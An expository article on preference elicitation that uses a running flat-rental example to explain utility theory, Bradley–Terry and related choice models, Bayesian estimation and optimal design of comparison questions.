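# Preference elicitation: recovering a hidden ranking, choosing the questions, and inferring rewards from behaviour

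## What preference elicitation tries to recover

Preference elicitation is the problem of finding out what someone prefers, and how strongly, from a limited number of answers or choices. It is used in settings ranging from product websites to clinical decisions. For example, a letting adviser with several vacant flats must recommend one to a client who will answer only a few questions. The flats differ in rent, size, noise and distance from work, and the client cannot give her a formula for weighing these against each other. So she asks which of two flats he would rather have, then asks about another two, and infers the rest of his preferences from his answers.

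Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, built an automated adviser of this kind and tested it on property listings from Madrid. After a short opening interview, the system asked 25 questions, each a choice between two homes, and then predicted how the user would order pairs from a separate set of 50 listings. The best version ordered 61% of the pairs correctly, compared with about half for guessing. A large language model (a program that generates text) simulated the users from written sketches of typical tenants. Its answers were not fully consistent, which may explain some of the errors. Still, the result suggests that 25 choices may reveal little about a user's preferences when each home has twelve features.

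Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, split the problem into two linked tasks. One is to find which outcomes a person prefers, assuming that at least a partial ordering of them exists. The other is to find how strongly the person prefers one outcome to another, assuming that they choose among gambles by expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.

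### Preference relations and ordinal utility

In a preference relation, $A \preceq B$ means that the client finds flat $B$ at least as good as flat $A$. If $B \preceq A$ also holds, he is indifferent; if not, he strictly prefers $B$. The relation is complete when it covers every pair of flats, and transitive when $A \preceq B$ and $B \preceq C$ imply $A \preceq C$. A relation with both properties ranks all the options from worst to best. Writers on elicitation usually call this a total order, though strictly it is a total preorder because it allows ties. A partial order is transitive but leaves some pairs uncompared.

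The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A client with cyclic preferences might swap flat $A$ for $B$ and $B$ for $C$, then pay a fee to swap $C$ for $A$. He ends up with his original flat, minus the fee, and he could make the same trades again.

Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. It is doubtful that a rational person must be able to rank these outcomes. Whether preferences are complete depends largely on what "prefer" means. If preferring an option is simply choosing it, any question that forces a choice produces a preference. But if a preference is a judgement that explains the choice, a client may tick a box without having one, and the adviser cannot tell that tick from a considered one.

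If there are finitely many options and the relation is complete and transitive, each option can always be given a number so that better-liked options get higher numbers. These numbers form an ordinal utility function. Only their order matters, so 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 900 represent the same preferences. This is enough for choices without risk, because the adviser can strike out the flats the client cannot have and offer him the highest-numbered one that remains.

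### Strength of preference and the standard gamble

Suppose three flats are left, and the client likes the one by the station least, the one by the market more, and the one by the canal most. He can sign for the market flat today, or apply for the canal flat with a 60% chance of success, knowing that only the station flat will be left if he fails. His ranking alone doesn't determine which option is better for him. If the flats score 0, 1 and 2, applying gives an average score of $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, which is higher than the market flat's 1. If the market flat scores 1.9 instead, the ranking is the same, but signing for that flat is now better than applying.

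What the adviser lacks is the position of the market flat on the way up from the station to the canal. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed to measure it with lotteries. She offers the client a choice between the market flat for certain and a lottery that gives him the canal flat with probability $p$ and the station flat otherwise. At high values of $p$ he takes the lottery, at low values the market flat, and somewhere in between he is indifferent. Say that this happens at $p = 3/4$. Set the utility of the station flat to 0 and that of the canal flat to 1, and then

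$$u(\text{market}) = \tfrac{3}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 0 = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

This procedure is called the standard gamble. The application is worth 0.6 on the same scale, so the client should sign for the market flat. Another client with the same ranking but an indifference point of 0.3 should apply for the canal flat.

These numbers form a cardinal utility function, in which the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful as well as the order. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so multiplying every utility by a positive constant or adding a constant to all of them does not change the preferences. The numbers also cannot be compared between people. Two partners looking for a home together may both put the market flat at 3/4, even though one loves the canal flat and the other thinks it is only the best of several bad options.

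The calculation assumes that the client values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a person chooses as if maximising expected utility if and only if his preferences over lotteries meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity (if $A \preceq B \preceq C$, some lottery between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$) and independence (if $A \preceq B$, then mixing each of them with the same chance of some third prize does not reverse the order). Measuring strength of preference therefore requires more than the partial order from which Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis start, because giving every outcome a single number makes every pair comparable.

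Many people violate independence. In the version of Maurice Allais's paradox that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. Most people would rather have 2,400 dollars for certain than a lottery with 33 tickets for 2,500 dollars, 66 for 2,400 and one for nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer 33 tickets for 2,500 dollars to 34 tickets for 2,400, when all the other tickets pay nothing. With the utility of nothing set to 0, the former choice implies

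$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)$$

and the latter implies the opposite, so no utility function fits both. In related experiments, according to the University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2*, 65% of people took the sure prize but only 25% took its counterpart in the other pair, where expected utility would have the two shares agree. This bears directly on the standard gamble, which always sets a certainty against a risk. If certainty has an attraction of its own, the measured utility of the middle option will probably come out too high.

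There are also practical problems. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes the usual medical form of the question. The interviewer asks a patient to imagine living with a certain condition, and then asks whether they would take a pill that cures it with probability $p$ and otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer varies $p$ until the answer changes. The result depends on the sequence of values tried, and patients' answers are least reliable near the indifference point, which is the point the interviewer is trying to find. Every outcome also needs its own sequence, and in the paper's prenatal testing problem, more than 70 outcomes remained after Chajewska and colleagues had removed the impossible and very unlikely ones. Clinicians had often used one "universal" utility function for all patients instead, which led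 to blanket advice such as testing every pregnant woman over 35.

### A latent ranking and the four parts of a procedure

Researchers call the client's ranking latent because nobody observes it. The adviser sees the client's answers, which are imperfect evidence of the ranking. When an experimenter repeats a choice between risky options, people give the same answer only about 75–85% of the time on average, a figure that Chen and Liu (2026) cite in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*. People can change their answers because their attention wanders, their mood changes or they misread the question, even when their underlying preference stays the same.

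Some methods assume that clients never make such errors. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) assumes that the client has a single true utility function and always answers correctly, so each answer eliminates every utility function inconsistent with it. This narrows the possibilities quickly, but one wrong answer permanently eliminates the true function. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, treat the existence of a true utility function as a "methodological convenience" and accept that people often construct some of their preferences while they are deciding.

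An elicitation procedure needs a prior belief about the person's utilities, a set of queries, a response model and a goal that determines when to stop. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives a compact version. The prior is a probability distribution over all the utility functions the person might have. Chajewska and colleagues suggest estimating it from the recorded utilities of similar people, which medical centres often collect. Without such records, the questioner can keep a set of possible utility functions with no probabilities attached and guard against the worst case in that set.

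A query can be a standard gamble, a choice between two options or a choice from a longer list. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) uses a less common kind, in which the user picks a favourite point on a curve of possible compromises between privacy and accuracy. The response model gives the probability of each answer for each utility function the user might have. Boutilier uses fixed error rates for standard gambles, while the Bradley–Terry model makes the probability of choosing one option over another depend on the difference between their utilities.

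Bayes' rule joins the parts. If $p(u)$ is the belief about the utility function $u$ before the query $q$, then after the response $r$ the belief is

$$p(u \mid q, r) \propto \Pr(r \mid q, u)\, p(u),$$

where the sign $\propto$ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one". This updated belief is the posterior, and it serves as the prior for the next question.

The station flat is still at 0 and the canal flat at 1, but the adviser now has no idea where the market flat lies between them. Her prior is therefore uniform from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.5. Applying for the canal flat is worth 0.6, so she would advise the client to apply. She asks him whether he would prefer the market flat for certain or an even chance of the canal flat or the station flat. She thinks he has a one in ten chance of answering wrongly, whichever he really prefers. He chooses the market flat. Values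 above 0.5 now have a total probability of 0.9 and values below it 0.1, so the mean becomes $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.70$. Expected utility is linear in the unknown value, so she needs only the mean to compare the options. Because 0.70 is more than 0.6, she now advises him to sign for the market flat.

She still doesn't know the market flat's utility precisely, but she doesn't need to. Chajewska and colleagues stop asking questions when the expected loss from following the current recommendation, compared with the best choice for that person, drops below a threshold set in advance. In this example the expected loss was 0.08 before the question and is 0.044 after it, so an adviser with a threshold of 0.05 would stop here. Boutilier also applies a penalty for each question, to reflect the effort of answering, and points out that some preferences have no bearing on the decision.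 If the canal flat had already gone, there would be no reason to ask about it. An adviser who wanted the client's full ranking of forty flats would have to keep asking questions for much longer.

### Asking questions and learning from records

Elicitation here means that the questioner chooses the queries. Preference learning is broader and covers fitting any model to preference data, including data already collected. For example, a film service that estimates its customers' tastes from what they happen to watch is learning passively. Elicitation and passive learning can overlap. Viappiani and Boutilier study systems that show a shortlist as both a recommendation and a question, since the user's pick gives information about their preferences.

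Bayes' rule works in the same way for a record of past choices as for an interview, but the record may lack the evidence needed to separate two explanations. Suppose every quiet flat that a client has viewed was also expensive, and he turned them all down. An adviser cannot tell from this history whether he objects to the rent or simply does not care about quiet. An adviser who can ask questions would have him choose between a cheap quiet flat and a cheap noisy one. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis estimate preferences from behaviour that they observe but do not influence, and they leave aside the choice of experiments.

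Behaviour over time needs some vocabulary of its own, which comes from the study of sequential decisions. A state is the situation at a given moment; in a search for a flat it might comprise the flats still available and the weeks left on the current lease. An action is what the agent does there, such as viewing, applying or waiting. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions. The reward function assigns a number to each state or to each action in a state (in Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's version, a probability distribution over such numbers). They take the agent's utility to be the sum of rewards from the present onwards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

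$$U_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The client's diary would show an observer his trajectory but not his rewards, which inverse reinforcement learning attempts to infer. Treating his utility as the sum of those rewards is itself an assumption about the form of his preferences. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give an example of a different form, in which an agent collects gold coins in a maze full of traps, and its utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out and zero if it does not.

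## How noisy answers become an estimated ranking

In the earlier example, the adviser assumed that her client would answer wrongly one time in ten, however close the two options were. But people probably make more mistakes when they like two options almost equally, so the response models in this section make the probability of each answer depend on the gap in utility. Most of these models deal with comparisons, because people find it hard to give precise numerical scores to options that differ in several ways (*As you like it*, 2018).

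### From noisy utilities to choice probabilities

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people perceive the value of each option with some error. Suppose a client's true utilities are 1 for the canal flat, 0 for the market flat and −1 for the station flat. Each time he compares two flats, he sees flat $i$ as worth $u_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $u_i$ is its true utility and $\varepsilon_i$ is a fresh random error, and he chooses the one that looks better.

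Thurstone assumed the errors were Gaussian. If each has a standard deviation of 1, their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the client chooses $i$ over $j$ with probability $\Phi\big((u_i - u_j)/\sqrt{2}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. Statisticians call this the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

The Bradley–Terry model follows from the same story with a different error distribution, the Gumbel, for which $\Pr(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. Write $s_i = e^{u_i}$ for the "strength" of flat $i$. The probability that its perceived utility falls below $x$ is then $F_i(x) = \exp(-s_i e^{-x})$. To find the probability that the client chooses $i$, take each value $x$ that flat $i$ might have, multiply its density by the probability that $j$ falls below it, and integrate:

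$$\Pr(i \succ j) = \int F_j(x)\,F_i'(x)\,dx = \int s_i e^{-x} \exp\!\big(-(s_i+s_j)e^{-x}\big)\,dx = \frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference in utility, written $\sigma(u_i - u_j)$. This client chooses the canal flat over the market flat with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and the market flat over the station flat with the same probability. He chooses the canal flat over the station flat with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.88$.

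Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect the reasons for using this formula. One is that if a perception is the largest of many small stimuli, its distribution often tends to a Gumbel, which gives Bradley–Terry, whereas the average of those stimuli tends to a Gaussian, which gives Thurstone's model. The choice rarely matters much, since the two fitted models are usually very similar. For example, Gaussian errors scaled to give a probability of 0.73 for a gap of one give 0.89 for a gap of two, against 0.88 under Bradley–Terry. Ernst Zermelo published the formula in the 1920s for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

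With these probabilities, if the adviser asks about each pair once, all three answers match the true order only 47% of the time. In another 13% of cases the answers form a cycle, even though the client has a stable ranking. A single cycle is therefore weak evidence of intransitive preferences, which no model of this kind can represent. This client is not unusually careless. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a client who gives the same answer both times when asked about a pair twice with probability 0.8, the middle of Chen and Liu's range for repeated choices, has a utility gap of about two on that pair.

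### Ranked lists

The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to longer lists. The client picks his favourite from the whole list with probability proportional to its strength, then picks again from what remains, and so on to the end. For a ranking of $k$ options, with $u_{(1)}$ the utility of the option he puts first,

$$\Pr\big((1) \succ (2) \succ \dots \succ (k)\big) = \prod_{j=1}^{k-1} \frac{e^{u_{(j)}}}{\sum_{\ell=j}^{k} e^{u_{(\ell)}}}.$$

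The client puts the canal flat first with probability $e/(e + 1 + e^{-1}) = 0.67$, and then puts the market flat ahead of the station flat with probability 0.73. So he gives the correct ranking 49% of the time. With two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

The model rests on Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on what else is on the list. The axiom fails when some options are nearly identical. Suppose another client likes the canal and market flats equally, so he picks each half the time. An identical flat then becomes vacant in the canal building. Under the model, his chance of choosing the market flat drops to a third, although he would presumably still choose it about half the time. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that researchers often accept this flaw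 because the model is mathematically convenient.

### Maximum likelihood

Suppose the adviser doesn't know the utilities and asks about each pair ten times. The table shows answers this client might give.

| Question | True probability of choosing the first flat | Times he chose it | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal or market? | 0.73 | 7 of 10 | 0.70 |
| Market or station? | 0.73 | 8 of 10 | 0.80 |
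| Canal or station? | 0.88 | 9 of 10 | 0.90 |

The likelihood is the probability of these answers for a given set of utilities. If the answers are independent of each other once the utilities are fixed, their probabilities multiply, and the logarithm of the likelihood is

$$\log L(u) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(u_i - u_j),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times the client chose $i$ over $j$. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the utilities that make this sum as large as possible. At the maximum, the expected number of wins for each flat equals the number it actually had. Here the canal flat won 16 times, the market flat 11 times and the station flat 3 times.

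Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe a simple way to find the estimates. Guess a strength for every flat, then replace each guess with

$$s_i \leftarrow \frac{\text{wins of } i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(s_i+s_j)},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the adviser asked about $i$ and $j$, and repeat. Starting from strengths of 1, the canal flat moves to $16/(5+5) = 1.6$, the market flat to 1.1 and the station flat to 0.3. Taking logarithms, and shifting them so that they sum to zero, gives utilities of 0.68, 0.31 and −0.99. A second pass gives 0.85, 0.29 and −1.14, and the values eventually settle at 1.02, 0.18 and −1.20. The procedure is reliable but slow. According to Fang and colleagues, a rearrangement of the same equations published in 2023 converges much faster in most settings.

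Sorting the estimates correctly puts the canal flat first, the market flat second and the station flat last. The estimated gaps are 0.84 and 1.38, although both true gaps are 1. A ranking is easier to recover than the utilities behind it, because the order is right whenever every estimate's error is less than half the smallest true gap.

The usual measure of error in a ranking is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs put in the wrong order. If the adviser had ranked the market flat above the canal flat, the distance from the true ranking would be 1; a complete reversal of the three flats would give 3. For forty flats the maximum is 780. Dividing the distance by the number of pairs gives the share ordered wrongly. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) uses the distance, summed over all the lists to be ranked, as its ranking loss.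 Every wrongly ordered pair counts equally, so swapping the two best flats adds as much to the distance as swapping the two worst, though only the first mistake is likely to affect what the client rents.

The adviser doesn't need to ask about every pair. Fang and colleagues survey proofs that, for pairs chosen at random, even the largest error among the estimates shrinks to zero if the number of questions grows in proportion to $n \log n$, where $n$ is the number of options. The number of pairs grows much faster, roughly as $n^2/2$. The proofs cover very large sets of options, so they give no guarantee for forty flats. The precision of the estimates, which the Fisher information measures, also depends on which pairs the adviser asks about.

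### What the answers leave undetermined

The formula depends only on differences in utility. Utilities of 101, 100 and 99 give exactly the same choice probabilities as 1, 0 and −1, so the adviser can't distinguish them, however many answers she collects. The usual remedy is a convention, such as making the utilities sum to zero. This works as long as the questions link all the flats. If she asks about pairs within the north and pairs within the south, but never about a northern flat and a southern one, she can't place the two groups on one scale.

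The choices also can't separate the size of the utilities from the amount of noise, because multiplying every utility and every error in the derivation above by ten leaves each choice unchanged. The adviser therefore can't distinguish a client who cares a great deal but answers carelessly from one who cares little but answers carefully. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the spread of the errors, so it in effect measures utility in units of noise. If a client is tired one day and his errors double in size, his utilities will appear to have halved.

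The ratios of the gaps do stay the same, as they do for the cardinal utilities from a standard gamble. Bradley–Terry infers them from how often the client chooses each flat, while the standard gamble infers them from the risks he will accept. This client's Bradley–Terry utility for the market flat is halfway between those for the canal and station flats, but he might not be indifferent between the market flat and an even chance of either of the others. The two scales agree only if his errors apply to his expected-utility scale and have the same distribution for every flat. An adviser would need some evidence that both conditions hold before using Bradley–Terry estimates to advise on a gamble.

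### Consistent answers and the need for a prior

Maximum likelihood works poorly when the client makes no mistakes. Suppose the adviser asks about each pair once, and the client chooses canal over market, market over station and canal over station. If the gap between neighbouring flats is 1, the likelihood of these answers is 0.47. With a gap of 2 it is 0.76, and with a gap of 5 it is 0.99. Widening the gaps always increases the likelihood, so the estimates diverge to infinity. They still rank the flats correctly, but the fitted model predicts every future answer with certainty after only three questions.

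In 1957, Lester Ford found the exact condition for finite estimates. For every way of splitting the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten one in the other. A single flat that wins all its comparisons violates this condition. With three flats and one question per pair, only a cycle, where each flat wins once, meets it, so maximum likelihood gives either equal utilities for all three or infinite ones. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that Thurstone's model has the same problem.

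Butler and Whelan's solution is to find the one-sided comparisons, assign them a probability of 1, and fit the rest as usual. This makes the calculation possible, but the predictions are still overconfident. A Bayesian approach deals with that too. With a prior $p(u)$, the posterior after a set of comparisons is

$$p(u \mid \text{answers}) \propto p(u) \prod_{i,j} \sigma(u_i-u_j)^{w_{ij}}.$$

Suppose the prior for each utility is Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This prior penalises very large utilities, so the posterior now has a peak. After the three consistent answers, the peak is at utilities of 0.59, 0 and −0.59. Using these values, the adviser would predict a probability of about 0.64 that the client will choose the canal flat over the market flat next time.

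The size of these estimates depends heavily on the prior. If its standard deviation is 2, the peak moves to about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. Because utility and noise are confounded, choosing the prior's width means guessing in advance how reliably the client will answer. Chajewska and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from similar people, which would help if those people answered about as carefully as the client.

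The shape of the prior also matters. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, sets out four requirements for a reasonable prior, including that relabelling the options or dropping one should not change the analysis. Several commonly proposed priors fail at least one requirement. Independent Gaussians meet all four, and so does a family of generalised logistic distributions that move the posterior's peak in the same way as adding some fictitious answers would.

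With more data the prior has less influence. For the thirty answers in the table, the posterior under the first prior peaks at 0.82, 0.14 and −0.96, somewhat closer together than the maximum likelihood estimates. The posterior also shows how far to trust the ranking. A Gaussian approximation centred on the peak gives a probability of about 90% that the client prefers the canal flat to the market flat, and about 97% that he prefers the market flat to the station flat. The expected Kendall tau distance between the adviser's ranking and the true one is about 0.13. For posteriors that a Gaussian approximates poorly, *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (2010) gives algorithms that draw samples of the utilities from the posterior.

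### Learning about options from their features

Asking a client the same question ten times is unrealistic. He would remember what he said before, and the answers would no longer be independent. It is also wasteful, because estimating a separate utility for each flat reveals nothing about a flat that nobody has asked about. Both problems ease if utility is a weighted sum of features, $u_i = \theta^\top x_i$, where the vector $x_i$ describes the flat and $\theta$ holds the client's unknown weights. The Bradley–Terry probability becomes

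$$\Pr(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(\theta^\top (x_i - x_j)\big),$$

so the comparison enters the calculation only through the difference vector $x_i - x_j$.

Suppose the features are quietness (1 or 0) and monthly rent in hundreds of euros. The client chooses a quiet flat at 1,200 euros over a noisy one at 1,000. The difference vector is $(1, 2)$, and his answer is evidence that he would pay an extra 200 euros for quiet. A quiet flat at 900 euros and a noisy one at 700 have the same difference vector, so his answer applies to them too, even if he has never seen either. For forty flats described by twelve features, the adviser has to estimate 12 weights instead of 39 gaps. If a feature has the same value for every flat, its difference is always zero, so the answers give no information about its weight.

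Mukherjee and colleagues make the same substitution in the Plackett–Luce model. They estimate $\theta$ by maximum likelihood and sort the items by $\theta^\top x_i$. Developers of large language models often replace the weighted sum with a neural network trained on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. With data of this kind, some such substitution is unavoidable because each answer appears in so few comparisons. HH-RLHF, one of the public datasets that Fang and colleagues list, has 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 answers, so each answer appears in only one comparison on average.

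A weighted sum assumes that more of a feature is always better or always worse. That is plausible for rent but not for size, since a client may find 40 square metres cramped and 200 too much to clean. The ideal-point model, which *PAL* (2024) credits to the psychologist Clyde Coombs, supposes instead that each person has a favourite point $w$ in the space of features, and that utility falls with distance from it. In the version that Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, use, the probability of choosing $p$ over $q$ is

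$$\Pr(p \succ q) = \sigma\big(k(\lVert w-q\rVert^2 - \lVert w-p\rVert^2)\big).$$

If size is the only feature, choosing a flat of 60 square metres over one of 100 suggests that the client's ideal is below 80. With more features, each answer suggests which side of a boundary halfway between the two options his ideal is on. The constant $k$ sets how reliable the answers are. At 0 they are like coin tosses, and as $k$ tends to infinity the errors disappear. Using the same $k$ for every pair implies that very different options are the easiest to compare. The confidence-aware response model in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption.

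Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, avoid fixing the shape of the utility function in advance. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the utilities of any set of flats have a joint Gaussian distribution. In their simplest version, the covariance between the utilities of two flats is

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2\big),$$

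which is 1 for identical flats and close to 0 for very different ones. When a client chooses one flat, the estimates for similar flats rise with it. The constant $\kappa$ controls how quickly this influence fades with distance, and Chu and Ghahramani choose it by finding the value that makes the observed answers most probable.

They combine this prior with Thurstone's Gaussian errors and approximate the posterior by a Gaussian centred on its peak. Finding the peak is a convex problem, so any local peak is also the highest one. For two new flats $r$ and $s$, with estimated utilities $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$, the predicted probability that the client prefers $r$ is $\Phi\big((\mu_r - \mu_s)/\sigma_*\big)$, where $\sigma_*$ covers both the noise in his answers and the remaining uncertainty about the two utilities. If neither flat resembles anything he has compared, the prediction stays close to one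 half.

Chu and Ghahramani tested the method on five datasets, using 100 to 1,000 comparisons for training and 20,000 for testing. It put 12% to 18% of the test pairs in the wrong order, and on three of the datasets it did significantly better than a support vector machine, a standard classification method. The comparisons came from known numbers such as house prices rather than from people's answers, and the higher number always won. The results therefore show that the method can recover a smooth function from consistent comparisons, but they give little evidence of how well it handles a real client's errors.

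## Optimal experiment design applied to comparison questions

So far the adviser has taken her comparisons as given. Optimal experiment design is the branch of statistics concerned with choosing which measurements to take. The adviser can use it to decide, before any answer arrives, what share of her questions to devote to each available comparison so that her estimate of the client's preferences is as precise as possible. Because the questions don't depend on earlier answers, she can print them as a questionnaire, and a company that needs thousands of comparisons can send them all out at once.

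### How much one answer reveals

Under the weighted-sum model, the client chooses the first of two flats with probability $p = \sigma(\theta^\top z)$, where $z$ is the difference vector. Let $y$ be 1 if he chooses the first flat and 0 if he chooses the second. The log-likelihood of his answer is

$$\ell(\theta) = y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The derivative of the logistic function $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so the gradient of $\ell$ simplifies to $(y-p)z$. Differentiating once more removes $y$ and leaves $-p(1-p)\,zz^\top$. The Fisher information is the expected value of this second derivative with its sign reversed:

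$$I(z) = p(1-p)\,zz^\top.$$

Fisher information measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak. If the peak is sharp, only a narrow range of weights fits the answers well. The information from independent answers adds up, and with many answers, the inverse of the total approximates the covariance matrix of the maximum likelihood estimate.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the client is equally likely to choose either flat. It falls to 0.20 for a utility gap of 1, 0.105 for a gap of 2 and 0.007 for a gap of 5. The adviser learns little from an answer she could have predicted. Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* summarise this as advice to measure where uncertainty is highest.

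The matrix $zz^\top$ also accounts for the direction of the comparison. In the earlier choice between a quiet flat and a cheaper noisy one, with difference vector $(1,2)$, the client's answer depends only on the sum $\theta_1 + 2\theta_2$. The adviser can't separate the weight on quiet from the weight on rent by repeating this question. She needs a comparison whose difference vector points in a different direction.

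### Comparing one plan with another

The factor $p(1-p)$ causes a complication, so it helps to start with a simpler, linear response model. Instead of choosing, the client states how much better he finds the first flat, and his answer is $\theta^\top z$ plus a random error with variance 1. Each answer then carries information $zz^\top$, whatever his weights are. If the adviser spends a share $\pi(z)$ of her questions on comparison $z$, the average information per question is

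$$V_\pi = \sum_z \pi(z)\, zz^\top.$$

After $n$ questions, the estimated weights have covariance $V_\pi^{-1}/n$, and the predicted utility difference for comparison $z$ has variance $z^\top V_\pi^{-1} z/n$. The number $z^\top V_\pi^{-1} z$ is the comparison's variance factor.

To rank plans, the adviser has to reduce the matrix to a single number. An A-optimal design minimises the trace of $V_\pi^{-1}$, which is the sum of the variance factors of the individual weights. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $V_\pi$, which minimises the volume of the confidence region, the set of weights that remain plausible after the answers. A G-optimal design minimises the largest variance factor among the available comparisons,

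$$g(\pi) = \max_z\, z^\top V_\pi^{-1} z.$$

Suppose the adviser can ask about ten pairs of flats. In nine pairs, the flats differ only in quietness, so the difference vector is $(1,0)$. In the tenth, they differ only by 100 euros in rent, so the vector is $(0,1)$. If she asks about each pair equally often, $V_\pi$ has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal, and she learns about rent from only one question in ten. The optimal design divides the questions equally between quietness and rent.

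| Plan | Variance factor for quietness | Variance factor for rent | Sum (A) | Determinant (D) | Largest factor (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair equally often | 1.11 | 10 | 11.11 | 0.09 | 10 |
| Half on each direction | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 2 |

If she asked about every pair equally often, she would need five times as many questions to reach the same worst-case precision. This multiple grows with the number of redundant pairs. With 999 pairs about quietness and one about rent, asking about every pair equally often would give a worst factor of 1,000, while the optimal design would still give 2.

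The estimate for rent improves, but the variance factor for quietness rises from 1.11 to 2. An adviser who cared about the average over the ten pairs would gain nothing, because both plans average 2. Asking about quietness in three quarters of her questions would lower the average to 1.6. G-optimality suits someone who wants to avoid a large error in any comparison.

The A-criterion also depends on units. If the adviser records rent in euros rather than hundreds of euros, the A-optimal design puts 99% of the questions on quietness, because the weight on a single euro and its variance are both tiny. The D-optimal design stays the same, since a change of units multiplies every design's determinant by the same factor.

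### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

In 1960 Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that D-optimality and G-optimality select the same designs. If the difference vectors span $d$ dimensions, three statements about a design $\pi$ are equivalent: it maximises $\log\det V_\pi$, it minimises $g(\pi)$, and $g(\pi) = d$. In the example $d$ is 2, so the optimal design has a worst-case factor of 2.

The main step of the proof is short. Averaged over the design's own questions, the variance factor is always $d$, because

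$$\sum_z \pi(z)\, z^\top V_\pi^{-1} z = \operatorname{tr}\big(V_\pi^{-1} V_\pi\big) = d.$$

The largest variance factor can't be smaller than the average, which is $d$, so $g(\pi)$ is at least $d$ for every plan. A comparison's variance factor is the rate at which $\log\det V_\pi$ grows as that comparison receives more weight. If a comparison's factor exceeded $d$, the adviser could increase the determinant by giving that comparison a larger share of the questions. This is impossible when the determinant is at its maximum, so no factor exceeds $d$ there.

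This argument also leads to a way to calculate the design. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm starts from any workable plan, finds the comparison with the largest variance factor, shifts some weight to it and repeats. The adviser can stop when the largest factor is close to $d$. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the optimal design geometrically, with every available difference vector lying inside the ellipsoid $z^\top V_\pi^{-1} z \le d$.

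At least one optimal design uses no more than $d(d+1)/2$ different comparisons. With forty flats and twelve features, that is at most 78 of the 780 possible pairs. The shares rarely give whole numbers of questions, and finding the best whole-number plan for a fixed budget is a hard combinatorial problem. Rounding every share up adds at most one question for each comparison in the design, which is harmless with a budget of thousands of questions but not with a budget of 25.

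The theorem also limits how precise any questionnaire can be. A choice between two flats carries at most a quarter of the information of a rating whose error has variance 1, because $p(1-p)$ never exceeds 0.25, so the variance of the worst-predicted comparison is at least about $4d/n$. The automated adviser tested on Madrid listings asked 25 questions about homes with twelve features. If utility were a weighted sum of those features, even the best 25 questions would leave a standard error of about 1.4 on the worst-predicted comparison, on a scale where a gap of 1 means that the client picks the better home 73% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take at least 192 questions. These figures use a large-sample approximation and ignore prior knowledge, which can partly make up for missing answers.

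### When the best questions depend on the answers

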